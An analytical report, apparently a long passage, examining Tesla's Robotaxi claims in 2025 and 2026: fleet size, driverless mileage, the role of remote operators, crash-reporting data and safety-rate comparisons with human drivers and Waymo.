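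The definition seems to have stayed the same from July to September 2026. 苏 reported that the driverless total at the end of September had grown eightfold in a quarter. That implies roughly 220,000 to 250,000 miles at the end of June, depending on how one reads "eightfold", well below the 380,000 announced three weeks later.

It is less clear whether the October safety report counts only driverless miles. It covers the period from 22 January, the day the first monitor left a car, which suggests that it does. But according to 刘's account, the seven cities in the report include one in California, where Tesla's cars had drivers. The total of 4.99 million kilometres fits the series of driverless figures, so the California cars probably added little or nothing to it.

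In December Tesla replaced "unsupervised" with "autonomous". Kothari noted that the company gave no further details, and that the 10 million miles might include supervised rides or test driving from before the paid service. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026) gives the fleet's pace in early December as about 230,000 miles a day, nearly three times the pace of six weeks before. Steady growth between those two rates would add about 6.3 million miles to October's 3.1 million, for a total of 9.4 million. That is close enough to 10 million to suggest that most of the miles were driverless, though a few hundred thousand may not have been. If the daily pace includes Bay Area cars, this estimate would not reveal their miles.

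### Registered, active and driverless cars

Estimates of the fleet's size in 2026 differ by a factor of fifty. Robotaxi Tracker showed about 20 active driverless Teslas in June. In October the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) put the fleet at about 1,000. In early December the tracker listed more than 1,300 vehicles, including Cybercabs.

Part of the gap is growth over four months, and the rest comes from what people count. A registered car has number plates, but it may be parked at the factory, in testing or waiting for a buyer. An active car has given rides recently. A driverless car is an active one with no monitor, and until the summer these were a minority of the active fleet. In December IT之家 put the number of Cybercabs registered in Texas at more than 1,000, while Tesla's latest figure for those working in Austin, from October, was a little over 300.

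Tesla's mileage provides a check on these counts. In early December the fleet of some 1,300 listed vehicles drove about 230,000 miles a day, or roughly 177 miles per vehicle. Between the end of June and 22 July, the driverless cars together drove about 6,000 to 7,000 miles a day, which would take 35 to 40 cars at 177 miles each. The tracker's figure of 20 for June therefore looks about right or slightly low, and the mileage is far too low for a fleet of hundreds of driverless cars at that time.

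The same calculation for the first half of October, when the fleet was driving about 60,000 miles a day and that figure was rising, gives 350 to 450 cars. NHTSA's figure of 1,000 was probably closer to the number of cars Tesla had available than to the number on the road on a given day. If many of the 1,300 vehicles listed in December were idle, each working car was driving more than 177 miles a day, and all these estimates are too high.

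The number of active driverless vehicles is the figure to compare with the one-million target in Musk's pay agreement. Even if all 1,300 vehicles were counted, they would make up about 0.13 per cent of that target.

### Area, hours, roads and waiting times

A driverless taxi can be of little use if its operating domain excludes many trips. Service area is the part of that domain that companies advertise most. Tesla's Austin zone covered about 272 square miles earlier in 2026, 443 in November and 689 in early December, when it reached the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. However, IT之家 reports that enthusiasts could not book rides everywhere inside the new boundary. In March, the one driverless car was confined to a small section of the zone, so the mapped area applied only to cars with monitors.

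Suburban streets are also wider than those in city centres and have fewer pedestrians, and fewer people in the suburbs want a taxi. A company can therefore more than double its service area by adding suburbs while barely increasing the difficulty of the driving or the number of trips it can serve.

刘 gives Tesla's service hours in October as 6 a.m. to midnight. A service that closes overnight misses people going home from bars and night shifts. They may have few other ways to travel, and serving them is among the best reasons for a car that needs no driver.

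Limits on weather and road type are easier to leave out of an announcement than limits on area, because they do not appear on a map. Tesla warned its first riders in Austin that bad weather could limit or stop the service. In 2025 it put the monitor behind the wheel on motorways, so the driver's seat was empty only on slower streets. A taxi that avoids motorways can serve a whole city and still take an hour for a trip that a human driver would finish in twenty-five minutes.

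When a company adds territory faster than it adds cars, its existing riders wait longer. If Tesla had spread 300 Cybercabs evenly over its November zone in Austin, there would have been one for every 1.5 square miles. In the December zone, there would have been one for every 2.3. The number of completed rides is therefore a better guide than area or fleet size, but Tesla's letters for the first half of 2026 don't include it.

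### Waymo and Motional as yardsticks

Waymo does publish ride counts. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas in February 2026. Waymo's fleet then was about 2,500 cars, all without monitors, so each car completed about 23 rides a day. Tesla had no driverless service near that scale at the time.

The gap has narrowed quickly. In October Musk declared victory after Robotaxi drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, replied that Waymo still drove seven times as many miles a week nationally. Both were right, but they compared different territories. Tesla started in Austin and has concentrated its Cybercabs there, while Waymo had only about 200 of its 2,500 cars in the city in February and offered them through Uber's app.

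Lambert's ratio and Tesla's mid-October pace imply that Waymo was then driving nearly 4 million miles a week. By early December Tesla was driving about 1.6 million miles a week, so if Waymo had not grown, its lead would have fallen from seven times to about two and a half. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads, while Tesla took less than eleven months from its first ride without a monitor. But Tesla had the advantages of starting after Waymo had shown that such a service could work and of launching mostly in states with few restrictions.

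Waymo remains far ahead in total distance, with over 200 million miles by August 2026. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* compared that lead with Tesla's first million miles and doubted that Tesla would close it. Waymo's totals also need dates, because EVXL reported 200 million driverless miles in February and Electrek reported 127 million a month later, apparently from an older count.

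Waymo's service is also limited to boundaries that the company draws within particular metropolitan areas, but its cars carried no employees, unlike Tesla's in 2025. The claim "driverless taxis in six metropolitan areas" would have been true of every Waymo car in the service in February 2026, but not of every Tesla car in its six cities in July, because monitors were still riding in Austin.

Motional, a robotaxi company controlled by the carmaker Hyundai, removed the safety drivers from its cars in Las Vegas in December 2026, nearly eleven months after Tesla's first driverless ride in Austin. Its passengers in one city can now ride without an employee in the car, the same kind of milestone Tesla could report in January. For both companies, the next questions are how many cars this applies to and how much of the city they cover.

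### How far the label ran ahead

The table sets the label at each stage beside the cars that were running.

| Date | Tesla's label | Employee in the car | Area | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Robotaxi | Monitor in front passenger seat | Part of central Austin | 10 to 12 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | "Robotaxi technology" | Driver at the wheel | San Francisco Bay Area | No clear figure |
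| January to March 2026 | Unsupervised rides in Austin | None in one car at a time, monitors in the rest | Small section of the Austin zone | One driverless |
| April to June 2026 | "Ramping Unsupervised" | None in some cars, monitors in others | Austin, Dallas, Houston | About 20 driverless in June |
| July 2026 | Live in seven metropolitan areas | Driver in the Bay Area, none in a growing share elsewhere | Three Texas cities, three in Florida, Bay Area | Perhaps 35 to 40 driverless |
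| August 2026 | Robotaxi | Apparently none in Austin | Austin | No clear figure |
| October 2026 | Robotaxi | None in most cars outside the Bay Area | Texas, Florida, Bay Area | About 1,000 by NHTSA's count, perhaps 350 to 450 at work |
| December 2026 | "Autonomous" miles, eight cities | None reported in Texas and Florida | Eight cities, with 689 square miles around Austin | Over 1,300 listed |

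Tesla used the Robotaxi name in Austin for exactly seven months before the first driverless ride, from 22 June 2025 to 22 January 2026. The service itself became driverless around 20 August 2026, about fourteen months after it launched. The longer figure better reflects what customers experienced, since someone who ordered a Robotaxi in March or April 2026 would almost certainly have found an employee in the front seat. The August date is uncertain by some weeks because it depends on when outside observers noticed that the safety monitors were gone.

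In the Bay Area the gap had lasted about a year and had not closed when James described the service in September 2026.

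## Remote staff behind cars with no driver aboard

A taxi with empty front seats may still have a person helping it from an office. Tesla and Waymo publish miles driven and cities served, but those figures do not show how much of the work these remote staff do. Most public information about the staff comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who sent 14 questions to seven companies in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

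All seven companies replied but refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). In a typical reply, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, described its staff's training, shifts and breaks at length but said only that the frequency of their help "varies".

### From a stuck car to a remote worker

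When a lorry is unloading across a driverless car's lane, the car's software can wait, look for another way round or request help. A request joins a queue, and a dispatch program assigns it to a free worker, who sees the street through the car's cameras. Zoox's staff can also hear what the car's microphones pick up and see what the software plans to do next.

In remote assistance, a worker answers a question from the car's software, which then decides whether and when to act on the answer. The question may be as simple as whether the last passenger left the car clean, or as complex as which path to take around the lorry. May Mobility's staff approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the car's normal rules. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent proposed a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross its path, and it merged once the road was clear. Waymo says that an answer takes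 seconds on average, and that the software resolves most of its questions before the agent replies.

In remote driving, a worker controls the car directly, which Tesla's letter to Markey describes as the last resort. Tesla's staff can first give advice, change a waypoint, restart the system or "nudge" the car a short distance forwards or backwards. If none of these works, a worker may drive, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph. The car accepts the worker's commands only after checks on the connection and the car's condition.

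In the same letter, dated 26 March 2026, Tesla said its Austin service had been "fully autonomous" since June 2025, although monitors were still riding in almost all the cars. It also told Markey that remote staff help only when the software or a rider requests it.

### Delay and lost connections

Any remote worker sees the road slightly late, and the car receives the worker's input later still. If a signal takes 150 milliseconds each way, the car responds to an event on the road 300 milliseconds late, plus the worker's reaction time. A car moving at 30 mph covers about four metres in 300 milliseconds. At 10 mph it covers 1.3 metres, and at 2 mph about 27 centimetres. Tesla's speed limit therefore removes much of the danger from this delay, though not all of it in a narrow space.

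Delay does less harm when remote staff advise the car than when they drive it, because the car can check an outdated answer against what its sensors detect now. Waymo gave this as its reason for avoiding remote driving.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
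| Tesla | Advise, nudge, or drive at up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas, California |
| Waymo | Advise | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from the Philippines | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Nuro reported a delay of 200 milliseconds. Motional reported 300 from the car to its staff and 80 in the other direction. Markey's staff concluded that each company set its own safety threshold, and they cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But that research concerns driving, while remote staff at most of these companies only give advice, and Markey's staff did not specify whether the 300 milliseconds in the research was one way or a round trip. Tesla, to which the research most clearly applies, gave no figure.

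If the connection fails during remote assistance, the car doesn't get an answer. Aurora, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox all told Markey that their vehicles would then come to a safe stop by themselves. If the connection fails during remote driving, the software must take over from the worker in a place it had already failed to get out of, though at walking pace it can probably stop. Tesla described checks on the connection before a worker takes control, but not what the car does if the connection fails while the worker is driving.

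Markey's staff argue that a car designed to pull over when it cannot reach a human depends on that human. It does depend on the human to finish the trip, but not necessarily to keep its passengers safe, because stopping by itself in a sensible place protects them.

Their better evidence comes from the National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Every company had assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is most convincing when the car's sensors can contradict the advice, as with the cyclist. It is weaker when the car requests help because its software cannot interpret the scene, since the software then has little to check the advice against.

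Waymo's remote staff became a political issue the day after Markey sent his letters, when the company's chief safety officer disclosed at a Senate hearing that some of them worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half do, and these workers hold Philippine driving licences. However, Waymo has let outsiders check its staff's work more than its rivals have. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of its remote centres and audited, among other things, whether the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance or amounted to remote driving. Waymo reports that it passed the audit.

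### Crashes with a remote worker driving

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts five crashes in which a remote worker was driving a Tesla robotaxi, three of them after Tesla began driverless rides on 22 January 2026. Motorhead is the newsletter of Brad Munchen, an analyst critical of Tesla, so his count needs checking. Tesla's reports to NHTSA and press coverage of them support three of the five crashes.

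The first crash happened in Austin in July 2025. A safety monitor asked for support because the car would not move forward. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the remote worker took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.

The second, also in Austin, happened before dawn one day in January 2026. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), a copy of the federal filing, contains Tesla's account. A monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote worker took over while the car was stationary. The worker then drove straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the car's front wing and a tyre.

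In May 2026 a Model Y with no passenger stopped at the end of a dead-end road in Houston. During the recovery it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026). Tesla's account is less clear than in the other two incidents on whether a person was driving. It describes the system as "supported remotely" and the worker as a "remote assistance operator", which could mean the worker gave the car a series of nudges. But Tesla entered the driver as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", which supports the view that a person was driving.

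Electrek counted Houston as the third such crash in July, so the other two on Munchen's list probably appeared in later filings. In that case, the January crash happened before the 22nd, and Munchen's reading is the only support for two of the three crashes in the driverless period.

Tesla reported all five crashes with its automated system "verified engaged", according to Motorhead, and the January and May reports confirm this for those two crashes. The entry could still be true, because NHTSA's order covers any crash in which the system was in use at some point in the thirty seconds before impact, even if the software had handed over control by then. But someone who reads only that field would blame the software for a human's mistake. The driver-type field is no more reliable. Tesla entered "None" for the January crash, even though its own narrative describes a remote worker in control,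 and Munchen found the same omission in one other report. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, warns that entries may be incomplete or unverified.

Every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek observed, because the reports leave out remote drives that ended without one. The five crashes could come from fifty remote drives or fifty thousand, and Tesla has not disclosed the total. Munchen's comparison with other companies is more useful. He found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021, which fits those companies' statements that their remote staff do not drive the cars.

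The two Austin narratives also conflict with what Tesla told Markey about who asks for help. In both, the safety monitor asked, so an employee in the car had noticed the problem and knew whom to call. Without a monitor, the software has to detect that the car is stuck, or a passenger has to report it.

Remote driving matters more for the Cybercab than for the Model Y, which a police officer or Tesla employee on the spot can get in and drive. This is impossible with the Cybercab because it has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). For now, Tesla's employees free stuck cars remotely. In December 2026, Musk told shareholders that the software that would let owners do this themselves was not ready, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. Until it is, private buyers will depend on Tesla's staff whenever their Cybercabs get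 stuck.

### Why remote driving can be compatible with Level 4

Level 4 requires a system to reach a safe stop by itself, but not to get going again. A car that recognises it cannot continue, pulls over and waits has therefore met the requirement, and a remote worker who then moves it is doing the job of a tow truck driver. Munchen, a critic of Tesla, accepts that the five crashes do not disqualify its cars from Level 4.

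Whether remote driving casts doubt on a Level 4 claim depends on where the car stopped. A car parked beside the kerb in a quiet street is safe, but one stranded across a junction or in the fast lane may not be. Tesla told Markey that remote driving lets it promptly move a vehicle "that may be in a compromising position". If that position is dangerous, the remote worker is completing the fallback that the system should have performed, and the Level 4 claim is in doubt.

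Waymo faces a small version of the same problem because it has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move. The car creeps forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from the lane of a high-speed road onto the shoulder. Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

SAE sets no limit on how often a Level 4 car may need rescuing. Few passengers would call a car self-driving if it stopped safely in every car park and needed a human to drive it out, but it could in principle still count as Level 4.

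### Fifteen cars per worker or 1,500

Two fleets at the same automation level can need very different numbers of remote workers. In a hypothetical example, both fleets average 20 mph with no employee in any car. Cars in the first fleet need one minute of remote help every 5 miles, or every 15 minutes, so one worker can serve at most 15 cars. Cars in the second need one minute every 500 miles, or every 1,500 minutes, so one worker can serve at most 1,500 cars.

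Both fleets are driverless and could be Level 4, but the first needs help a hundred times as often. With a million cars on the road at once, it would need about 67,000 remote workers on duty, while the second would need about 670.

Real companies would need more staff than this, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. Suppose one worker looks after cars of the second kind, and requests come at random and vary in length, averaging one minute. With 750 cars, the worker is busy half the time and the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about one minute. With 1,350 cars, the worker is busy nine-tenths of the time and the average wait is nine minutes, a long time for a car to block a lane. Pooling workers, as Waymo does, shortens the queue considerably.

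If a worker costs $30 an hour, the first fleet pays at least 10 cents a mile for remote help and the second a tenth of a cent. Ten cents a mile would reduce profits but not ruin a taxi business that charges a dollar or more a mile, so a service could be profitable even if its cars often need help.

The best available figures come from Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors stopped funding in December 2024. In November 2023, shortly after California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, The New York Times reported that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for each car. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on the forum Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, that many requests resolved themselves before a person looked, and that reducing the rate further would not save much money. Cruise also told CNBC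 that a car started a remote session every four to five miles.

Both accounts can describe the same fleet. At 20 mph, a session every four to five miles means one every 12 to 15 minutes. If sessions took up 2% to 4% of the time, each lasted roughly 15 to 35 seconds. By the arithmetic above, one worker could have served at most 25 to 50 cars. Cruise's cars were much closer to the first imaginary fleet than to the second, although they carried passengers with nobody at the wheel.

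Waymo's figures allow only a rough estimate of how many moving cars there are per remote agent. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, including cars that were parked, charging or being cleaned. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, an average of about 24,000 miles an hour, or 340 for each agent on duty. If the cars averaged 20 mph, that would be about 17 moving cars per agent.

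These figures also give an upper limit on the help Waymo's cars received. If all 70 agents had been busy every minute, the cars would have received one minute of help for every 5.7 miles, nearly as much as in the first imaginary fleet. The true amount must be lower, because agents take breaks and wait for requests, and some of them deal with collisions and the police. If they spent a tenth of their time answering cars, the cars would have received one minute of help for every 57 miles. Waymo told Markey that its requests per mile had fallen materially over time, but did not say from what level.

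### The figures that would separate the two fleets

Requests per mile would be the most direct measure of how much the cars rely on remote staff. Waymo objects that the number is "not material", because the software resolves most requests before anyone answers. May Mobility objects that companies do not count requests in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Both objections are reasons to publish a better number, such as the requests per thousand miles that a person answered and the minutes of staff time they took. Waymo also treats the detailed figures as trade secrets, but that argument is stronger for technical details of what confuses a car than for a single average.

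The share of miles driven remotely would show whether a company's remote staff drive its cars or only advise them, but it will nearly always look tiny because recoveries are short. A car that needs a human to drive it 50 metres once every 100 miles is driven remotely for about 0.03% of its distance, yet in ordinary taxi work it gets badly stuck several times a week. Companies should therefore report both the share and the number of remote drives per thousand miles. The second figure would also allow Tesla's five crashes to be expressed as a rate.

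The number of vehicles per remote worker is the easiest figure to collect and to inflate. A company can raise it by counting parked cars, or by employing fewer workers and letting stuck cars wait longer. A useful version would include the number of cars carrying or collecting passengers in a given hour, the number of remote workers on duty in that hour, and how long cars waited for an answer.

A low request rate could also mean that cars are failing to request help when they should, the danger Koopman warned of. Readers would therefore need crash and traffic-violation records alongside all three figures.

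## Crash rates, incident-free miles and disengagement counts

Companies often answer doubts about a self-driving milestone with a safety figure. They can improve the figure by choosing which events to count, which miles to include and which drivers to compare their cars with. A crash rate below that of human drivers can make it seem less important who is watching the cars.

### Zero notable incidents in 380,000 miles

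Elluswamy told investors in July 2026 that Tesla's driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", but he did not define "notable". According to Fox Business, he added that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". The count of zero therefore excluded collisions in which other road users had hit Tesla's cars.

Federal filings partly support Elluswamy. Filings from mid-June to mid-July, reviewed by the news site EVwire, show that other vehicles hit two stationary driverless Teslas, with no injuries. But the Model Y that struck a tree stump in Houston in May was moving, at 2 mph, while Tesla's remote staff were recovering it. Tesla may have left out that crash because a person was probably driving, or because the car had no passenger. Either reason would be defensible, but Elluswamy gave neither.

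Even an accurate count of zero crashes is weak evidence of safety if the fleet has driven only a short distance. Suppose crashes of a given kind happen at random at a steady average rate, and a fleet should expect *m* of them over some distance. The chance of seeing none is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3. After *n* miles without such a crash, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

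| Miles without an event | Highest rate still plausible, per million miles | Equivalent to one event every |
|---|---|---|
| 380,000 | 7.9 | 127,000 miles |
| 3.1 million | 0.97 | 1 million miles |
| 10 million | 0.3 | 3.3 million miles |

Waymo's researchers estimated in 2023 that human drivers had about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles on the city streets where its taxis then ran. Tesla's 380,000 miles without an injury crash were too few to rule out a rate nearly three times as high. According to the blog Live in the Future, a human driver would have had a 34.8% chance of driving that far without one. Tesla would have needed about 1.1 million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than the human rate.

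Tesla's reported record of no injuries covers only the 3.1 million miles its fleet had driven by 18 October. Sina Auto's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), an account of the December shareholder meeting, gives that record next to a later total of 10 million miles.

The rule also assumes that the definition of an event was fixed beforehand. If just one of the incidents Tesla left out belonged in the count, the upper limit at 380,000 miles would rise from 7.9 to 12.5 per million miles. Rarer harms take much longer distances to assess. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

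### NHTSA's crash reporting order

Most public data on crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance come from reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01. The order has been in force since June 2021 and covers crashes in which the system was in use within thirty seconds before impact. For automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), companies must report even crashes that only damage property, if the damage exceeds $1,000. For Level 2 driver assistance, they must report only more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist.

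A scraped fender belongs in the crash data if the car was a driverless taxi in Austin, but it need not appear if the car was a Bay Area Robotaxi, where an employee at the wheel supervises FSD. Removing the employee can therefore increase the number of reports even if the driving stays the same.

The order does not collect mileage, so its data alone cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA also warns that a company's access to crash data may affect what it reports. Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically, while a carmaker without such a connection may learn of a crash only when a customer complains.

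Until May 2026, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold every crash narrative as confidential business information. It then released all 17 narratives, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. The average speed was 5.9 mph, according to EVwire's archive, and in several cases a bus, a scooter or another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla.

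They had also made a serious correction harder to follow. Bloomberg found that Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash as property damage only, then filed again in December to add minor injuries and hospitalization.

The driver-assistance reports are still hard to use. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. None of the four had been publicly linked to Autopilot (Tesla's older driver-assistance system) or FSD. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, could not tell from the redacted records which of the two systems had been in use.

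### Twenty-four driverless crashes

Munchen's newsletter, Motorhead, counts 24 crashes of driverless Robotaxis in NHTSA's data through September 2026, over nearly 2 million miles. There were three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Another 19 crashes had happened with safety monitors aboard. Other published accounts of the filings match at least four of the 24: the Houston stump, the two stationary cars and a Dallas pothole described below. The total depends on Munchen's reading of the data.

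His article describes a surge in August and September and argues that crashes rose faster than miles, but Tesla's announced mileage suggests that the crash rate fell. The driverless fleet had its first nine crashes in roughly 460,000 miles through the end of July, or about 20 per million miles. It had the next 15 over about 1.5 million miles, or 10 per million. With so few crashes, the drop could be due to chance, but the figures do not show that the cars were getting worse.

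Over the whole period, Tesla's cars had 24 crashes in 2 million miles, or 12 per million. That is six times NHTSA's human rate of about one crash every 500,000 miles, or 2 per million, but the human rate counts only police-reported crashes, so the comparison probably overstates the difference. Journalists made a similar comparison in February 2026, when Tesla had reported 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000. That was about nine times the rate of police-reported human crashes and, according to EVXL, about 3.5 times the human rate after allowing for unreported crashes. Grzelewski's headline rounded the difference to four.

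Even after adjusting for unreported human crashes, the comparison between robotaxis and human drivers is not fair. NHTSA estimates that 60% of human crashes with only property damage go unreported, but that estimate does not cover every minor scrape that a robotaxi company's cameras record. People who nudge a bollard at 2 mph seldom tell the police, and many tell no one. The national figure for human drivers also includes long motorway journeys, on which they crash less often per mile than in city traffic.

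Injury crashes allow a fairer comparison because people are more likely to report them. At 2.8 per million miles, human drivers would have had between five and six injury crashes over the distance that Tesla's driverless cars covered by September. Munchen, a critic of Tesla, found one. At the human rate, there would be one or none only about 3% of the time. This is better evidence for Tesla than the "zero notable incidents" claim.

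### The rider in Dallas

Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report, published on 22 October 2026, lists no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists between 22 January and 18 October. Tesla used police data to estimate that human drivers would have had nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments over the same distance, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-generated news brief. The one injury crash Munchen cites, which he says required hospitalization, falls within that period.

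It is probably the Dallas crash in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, which summarises a federal filing from September 2026. A Model Y with two riders drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one rider alleged having sought medical care. The filing lists the severity as minor, with hospitalization.

Both statements can be true because they use different definitions. On NHTSA's form, companies enter the highest injury severity *alleged*, so a rider's claim is enough. Tesla compares its record with police data, and police would rarely file a report on a passenger jolted by a pothole. If Tesla counts only the kinds of injuries that appear in police reports, its method is consistent, but it should say "no police-reported injuries" instead of "no injuries". Tesla may instead have decided that hitting a pothole is not a collision.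 It has not publicly explained which rule it applied.

The dispute over the Dallas rider affects the claim of "zero" more than the crash rate. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes. A fleet with the same rate as those drivers would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of having one or none, so Tesla's result would still be good with the Dallas rider included, provided that its estimate is fair for the streets and hours its taxis cover.

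Tesla can also properly leave some injuries in its own cars out of its count. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the Cybercab had eight crashes in the two months after its Austin launch. Four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 mph. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard, which a report on driverless taxis would not cover.

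### One ninth as many major collisions

Tesla makes a larger claim for FSD in customers' cars. According to Sina Auto, Tesla said in December 2026 that these cars had major collisions at one ninth of the US average rate, minor collisions at one seventh, and collisions off the motorway at one sixth. The cars drive billions of miles, so the difference is not due to chance, but the comparison has other weaknesses.

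The person at the wheel is the most important factor in interpreting a supervised system's crash rate. If software would cause a serious crash every 10,000 miles when left alone, and a driver corrected 499 of every 500 such mistakes, together they would crash once every 5 million miles. Tesla claimed about that distance between major collisions for FSD in November 2025 (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). Much better software with a less attentive driver could produce the same figure. Because the crash rate measures the software and driver together, nobody can work out the software's share without knowing how often the driver prevented a crash.

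Drivers also choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off in snow or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as manual driving. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active within five seconds before impact, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*. That includes crashes after a last-moment takeover, but Tesla doesn't count a crash if the driver took over ten seconds earlier, even though it is within NHTSA's thirty-second window.

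Tesla defines a major collision differently for its own cars than for the US average. It counts its own cars only when an airbag or another irreversible restraint deploys. For the US average, according to its website, it counts every vehicle in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. A car with a dented bumper can therefore count towards the national rate because the other car was towed, while a Tesla with the same dent and no restraint deployment would not count. This makes the average driver look worse, though Tesla does not publish enough to show by how much.

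The mix of roads explains less of FSD's apparent safety advantage than critics sometimes suggest. City miles made up 42% of FSD driving in Tesla's October 2026 report, up from 36% a year earlier, according to Motorhead. About two thirds of all US driving is off motorways. If FSD crashed exactly as often as human drivers on each kind of road, with one crash per million motorway miles and three per million elsewhere, its mix of roads would make it look about a fifth safer than the average driver, far short of nine times safer. Tesla publishes separate figures for the two kinds of road, but it has no national rate for each, so it estimates them by applying the split among its own manually driven cars. It estimates the national rate of minor collisions in the same way.

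The choice of comparison group probably has a greater effect on how safe FSD appears. The national average includes old cars without automatic emergency braking, drunk drivers, and teenagers in their first year on the road. Tesla calls manually driven Teslas the "most direct and statistically valid" comparison. These cars have the same hardware as those using FSD and many of the same owners, although drivers still choose which miles to drive with FSD.

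Munchen argues that the trend is worsening. In the first nine months of 2026, he found 414 airbag crashes off motorways and 536 on motorways with Tesla's driver assistance in use, up 186% and 160% from a year earlier. FSD subscriptions grew by about 67% in the year to September. Either subscribers used the system far more, which is plausible as it improved, or crashes per mile increased. The federal counts are not enough to tell which, because they also include Autopilot crashes.

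None of this shows that supervised FSD is dangerous. A driver and the software together may well crash less than either would alone. But the record Tesla advertises comes from the two together, and a Robotaxi without a monitor has only the software.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's safety record is easier to interpret because it covers only cars with nobody at the wheel and spans so many miles. The total had reached 271 million by the end of June 2026, Lambert reported. In its June update, which analysed the 220 million miles to March, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars were in 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer with any reported injury. By September, Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95%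 Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

Waymo's researchers published a method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, with results for 56.7 million miles, that tries to compare its cars and human drivers on equal terms. Waymo's crash figures come from its reports to NHTSA. The human figures come from police records and mileage in the same cities, adjusted for where Waymo's taxis drive within each city. The method defines crashes by outcome, which excludes bumper scrapes from both totals, and includes crashes regardless of fault.

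In March 2026, Waymo's safety page listed both the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, so readers can calculate approximate totals.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 38 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 277 | 47 |
| Any reported injury | 663 | 119 |
| Pedestrian injured | 67 | 5 |
| Cyclist injured | 46 | 7 |

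A company's report of 119 injury crashes is more useful to readers than a report of zero, because 119 is large enough to produce a stable rate. Three serious crashes are too few to do so, and the 95% interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from 77% to 98%. The rise in the estimated reduction from 92% in March to 95% in September is therefore not evidence of improvement.

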